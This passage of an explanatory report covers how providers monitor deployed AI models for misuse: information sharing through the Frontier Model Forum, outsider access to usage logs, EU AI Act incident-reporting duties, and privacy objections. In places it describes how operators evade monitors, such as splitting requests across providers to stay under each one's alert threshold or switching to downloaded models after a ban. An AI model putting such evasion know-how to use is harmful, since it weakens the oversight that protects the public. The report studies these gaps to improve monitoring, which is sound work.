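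These parties often can't combine what they know. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the views of more than 250 workshop participants and reviewed 87 papers for the NIST publication *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They report that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Participants were still asking who should do the monitoring and when a company should pass its findings to others in the chain.

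### Models that people run privately

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run the model. If someone offers the model to others from a rented server, whoever hosts the service still receives the usage data. But if someone runs the model on their own computer, nobody else receives any. The developer can't ban this person and, as one participant quoted by Rao and colleagues observed, can't take the model back either.

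Private models also limit what monitoring of hosted models can achieve. A criminal whose account is banned can continue with a downloaded model. The operators of exploit_agent could have done this, since some of their models already ran locally. A ban is still useful if the hosted model is considerably better at the task, but it becomes less useful as downloadable models improve.

Outsiders may still notice the effects of misuse. A bank may see fraud, an email company may see phishing messages, and a security firm may see malware. But this evidence appears only after someone has used a model, and it rarely shows which one.

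### When one operation uses several providers

An operation can also escape notice by dividing its work among providers. Suppose each of three providers investigates an account after ten suspicious requests. An operator who makes eight at each makes 24 without being investigated, although a monitor that covered all three would have raised an alert at the tenth. Some operators already use several providers for other reasons, as the dating-app studio did.

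The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. The six companies taking part are the founders (Google through its laboratory DeepMind), Amazon and Meta. They may share three kinds of information:

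- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as the identity of people trying to break into or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security, which includes improving systems that detect anomalous behavior. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It gives no figures, and neither description suggests that members pool their usage logs. A romance scam that uses a model in an ordinary way doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories.

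In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese efforts to copy their models through distillation. FDD (2026), a think tank, called this a strong first step but argued that further sharing would need more explicit government oversight.

Sharing findings helps a company look for operations that another company has already discovered. If one provider finds an unusual file name in a hacking campaign, the other five can search for it. But this doesn't help with the operator who made eight requests at each of three providers, because none of the three has a finding to share. To catch that operator, they would have to compare weak evidence about accounts that none of them had investigated.

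AI companies might do this without exchanging conversations. Each could hash the payment details on its mildly suspicious accounts with a shared secret key, and they could then compare the hashes for matches. Many innocent people use two AI services, so a match should lead only to a closer look. The method would miss anyone who used a different card at each company, and it wouldn't cover providers that hadn't joined. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with other frontier AI companies.

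### Forms of outside access

Outsiders could get access to usage data in at least six ways.

| Form of access | What an outsider could check | Main weakness or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Published aggregates | Whether a company's figures are consistent over time | The company chooses what to publish |
| Donated chats | How often a monitor wrongly flags people who volunteer | People who misuse models are unlikely to volunteer |
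| Queries run by the developer | How common a pattern is across all its traffic | The outsider has to trust that the query ran properly |
| Secure rooms | Whether flagged conversations really were misuse | Strangers read private conversations |
| Embedded evaluators | How the company handles cases from alert to decision | The evaluator may become dependent on the company |
| Regulators' demands | Whether the company follows the law | The public may learn little |

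Aggregates are the easiest usage data to publish, but they can leave out whole subjects. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of WildChat, notes that recent usage reports from AI companies don't mention erotic or pornographic content. Yet Anthropic's safety team had found coordinated accounts producing explicit role-play by 2024, so at least one company's traffic has included it. An outsider who has only the reports can't tell whether a subject is missing because it is rare or because the company was embarrassed to report it.

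Researchers can study chats that users donate, without depending on the company's choices. In the European Union, the GDPR gives people a right to obtain the personal data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used this right to get their ChatGPT histories and gave them to researchers. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, more than in the other datasets the researchers compared, and their histories covered longer periods. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that a data company had paid people to share.

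Donated histories are real usage logs, and outsiders have used them to draw conclusions about how donors' habits changed or which answers donors found hard to follow. Each history is also long enough to build a baseline for one account, and researchers can ask the donor whether a flag was wrong, which providers can seldom do. But the samples are small. If a monitor wrongly flagged none of 300 honest donors, its true false positive rate per account could still be as high as 1%. Donations are even less useful for measuring recall. If one account in 1,000 were engaged in misuse, a random sample of 300 accounts would have only a 26% chance of including one, and a sample of volunteers would have a lower chance.

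A developer can run queries for outsiders over far more conversations. But the outside groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot received only descriptions of clusters, so they couldn't measure how often Anthropic's safety monitors were wrong. A developer could run an outsider's detector on its logs and return only the number of flags. To check that the query covered the right data, the outsider could first send, from several accounts, 50 prompts containing an invented phrase, then ask the developer how many conversations contained it.

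A secure room would let outsiders read conversations on the provider's computers without taking copies. If they read 400 randomly chosen alerts and found that 80 were real misuse, they could estimate precision, the share of alerts that are real misuse, at about 20%, give or take four percentage points. The outsiders would have to draw the sample themselves, because the provider could otherwise leave out its worst mistakes. The sample would not include customers that hold their own logs, so the estimate would not apply to them.

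An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for months with access similar to an employee's. This person could see which alerts staff dismissed, whether anyone reopened them, and what happened when a threshold changed. A participant quoted by Rao and colleagues complained that outside evaluations are often one-off events, which can't show whether a monitor still works six months later. A company that pays the evaluator, or can end the arrangement, may get a more favorable report. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives.

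Outsiders can partly measure a monitor's recall without reading any customer's conversations. With the provider's permission, an evaluator could plant test accounts and keep the list secret. The provider would hand over hashes of every account it had flagged before the evaluator revealed which accounts were tests. The result would have the usual weaknesses of planted accounts but be much harder for the provider to influence.

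### Proposals for wider access

Many proposals for outside access concern the model instead of its users. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites Bucknall and Trager's 2023 work on structured access, in which outsiders study a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy. It argues that existing interfaces don't give researchers enough depth or flexibility, but that developers legitimately fear theft and misuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides the problem into access to the model, information about it, and the time evaluators have.

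Such access can reveal a model's capabilities but not how people have used it. A researcher who has studied every part of a model still won't know whether a thousand accounts used it for phishing last week. However, developers could apply the same principle of controlled access to logs, for example by running queries for researchers.

Stein and colleagues want governments to connect information about where companies have built AI into their products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. They draw partly on medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration combines population data with doctors' observations and can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it. For AI, they suggest that governments start by requesting figures such as the number of users, use by industry and region, and how often applications let a model use tools.

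Governments could ask companies for usage data voluntarily, require it by law, or support independent researchers who collect it. Voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but the companies that answer most fully may not be typical. The British statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, which Stein and colleagues offer as an example of regular sharing that doesn't expose individual transactions.

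Their list would help a government see that hospitals had come to depend on one model, but it wouldn't show whether anyone was monitoring that model well. The government would need other figures to judge that, such as the number of alerts per month, the share that staff reviewed, the share that proved to be misuse, and the results of tests with planted accounts. It could collect all of these without holding anyone's conversations.

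### What the rules require

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties, but following it is voluntary. The people who led the drafting of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the duties, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

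Companies that sign the Code must monitor their models after release. The Code lists 11 examples of how to do this, including privacy-preserving logging, metadata analysis, and checks of public forums, known malware and software repositories for signs that the models were used. A company has to take the examples into account but doesn't have to adopt any particular one, so the Code doesn't require anomaly detection.

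Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, to the models' written reasoning where it is available, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories generally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The required access doesn't include usage logs. Scientific collaboration is one of the 11 examples of monitoring, so a company could share logs with academics as part of its monitoring, but it doesn't have to.

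The rules on serious incidents are stricter. A company must send a first report to the EU's AI Office within a set time after learning that its model was, or may well have been, involved in one.

| Result of the incident | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
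| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

While the incident remains unresolved, the company sends updates at least every four weeks. Its final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and should include the inputs that contributed to the incident and any connected patterns found in monitoring, such as near misses. The company has to keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years, but it does not have to keep everyone's conversations for that long.

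A company with a short retention period may struggle to meet these duties, because it may have deleted the inputs before it learns of the incident. If the customer holds the logs, the company will need the customer's help. Under the Code, companies report what they know, so missing prompts aren't automatically a breach. But its introduction justifies keeping relevant records beforehand on the grounds that information may be lost before anyone recognises an incident.

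The deadlines also weaken the incentive to monitor well, because they run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. A company with a poor monitor will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. The Code reduces this problem by having companies also review police reports, news and social media, but some misuse can be found only in usage data.

Regulators can ask for more than these reports. Article 91 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission request any information necessary to assess whether a provider complies. This seems broad enough to cover statistics about a monitor, and perhaps a sample of logs if the Commission could show it needed them. Article 92 is about the model itself. According to the European Commission's official summary, *Article 92*, the Commission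 can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code. Enforcement of these powers begins on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

In the United States, the NIST publication by Rao and colleagues imposes no duties. It reports that trusted standards are lacking and that participants were unsure what to measure or what to do after detecting an anomaly. Regulators will find it hard to judge whether a company monitors its models well until there is more agreement on these points.

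### The case against wider access

The most serious objection is privacy. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a researcher, and removing names doesn't always protect them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) studies what AI systems can infer from donated chats after identifying details are removed. The study also collected data on Indian participants' caste but left it out of the analysis because predicting caste was so sensitive. Donors can consent to such a study, but the friends and relatives they mention usually haven't consented.

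This is a strong argument against publishing logs or giving many people copies. It is a weaker argument against letting one trained evaluator read 400 alerts in a secure room, because the provider's own staff may already read flagged conversations. But the evaluator is one more stranger reading them, and customers who refused to let Anthropic's staff read their records are unlikely to let an outsider do so. The evaluator should therefore begin with counts and planted accounts, and read conversations only to answer the questions that remain.

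Companies also worry about trade secrets. Figures on use by industry or region could help a competitor find customers. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that publishing some of the information may promote competition, since the largest companies currently keep it to themselves. Companies could give the figures to a regulator in confidence, though Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries. The objection is also weaker for some data, such as a monitor's false positive rate, which would be of very little use to a competitor looking for customers.

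Finally, openness might teach people how to avoid detection. Even results without technical details could help them. For example, a report that one provider catches only 20% of scams would attract scammers to it. But secrecy offers limited protection, because a well-funded operator can open many accounts, use them in different ways and see which ones the provider bans. A reasonable compromise is to give evaluators and regulators the exact settings and results, and to publish broader figures after the provider has had time to fix the weaknesses they reveal.
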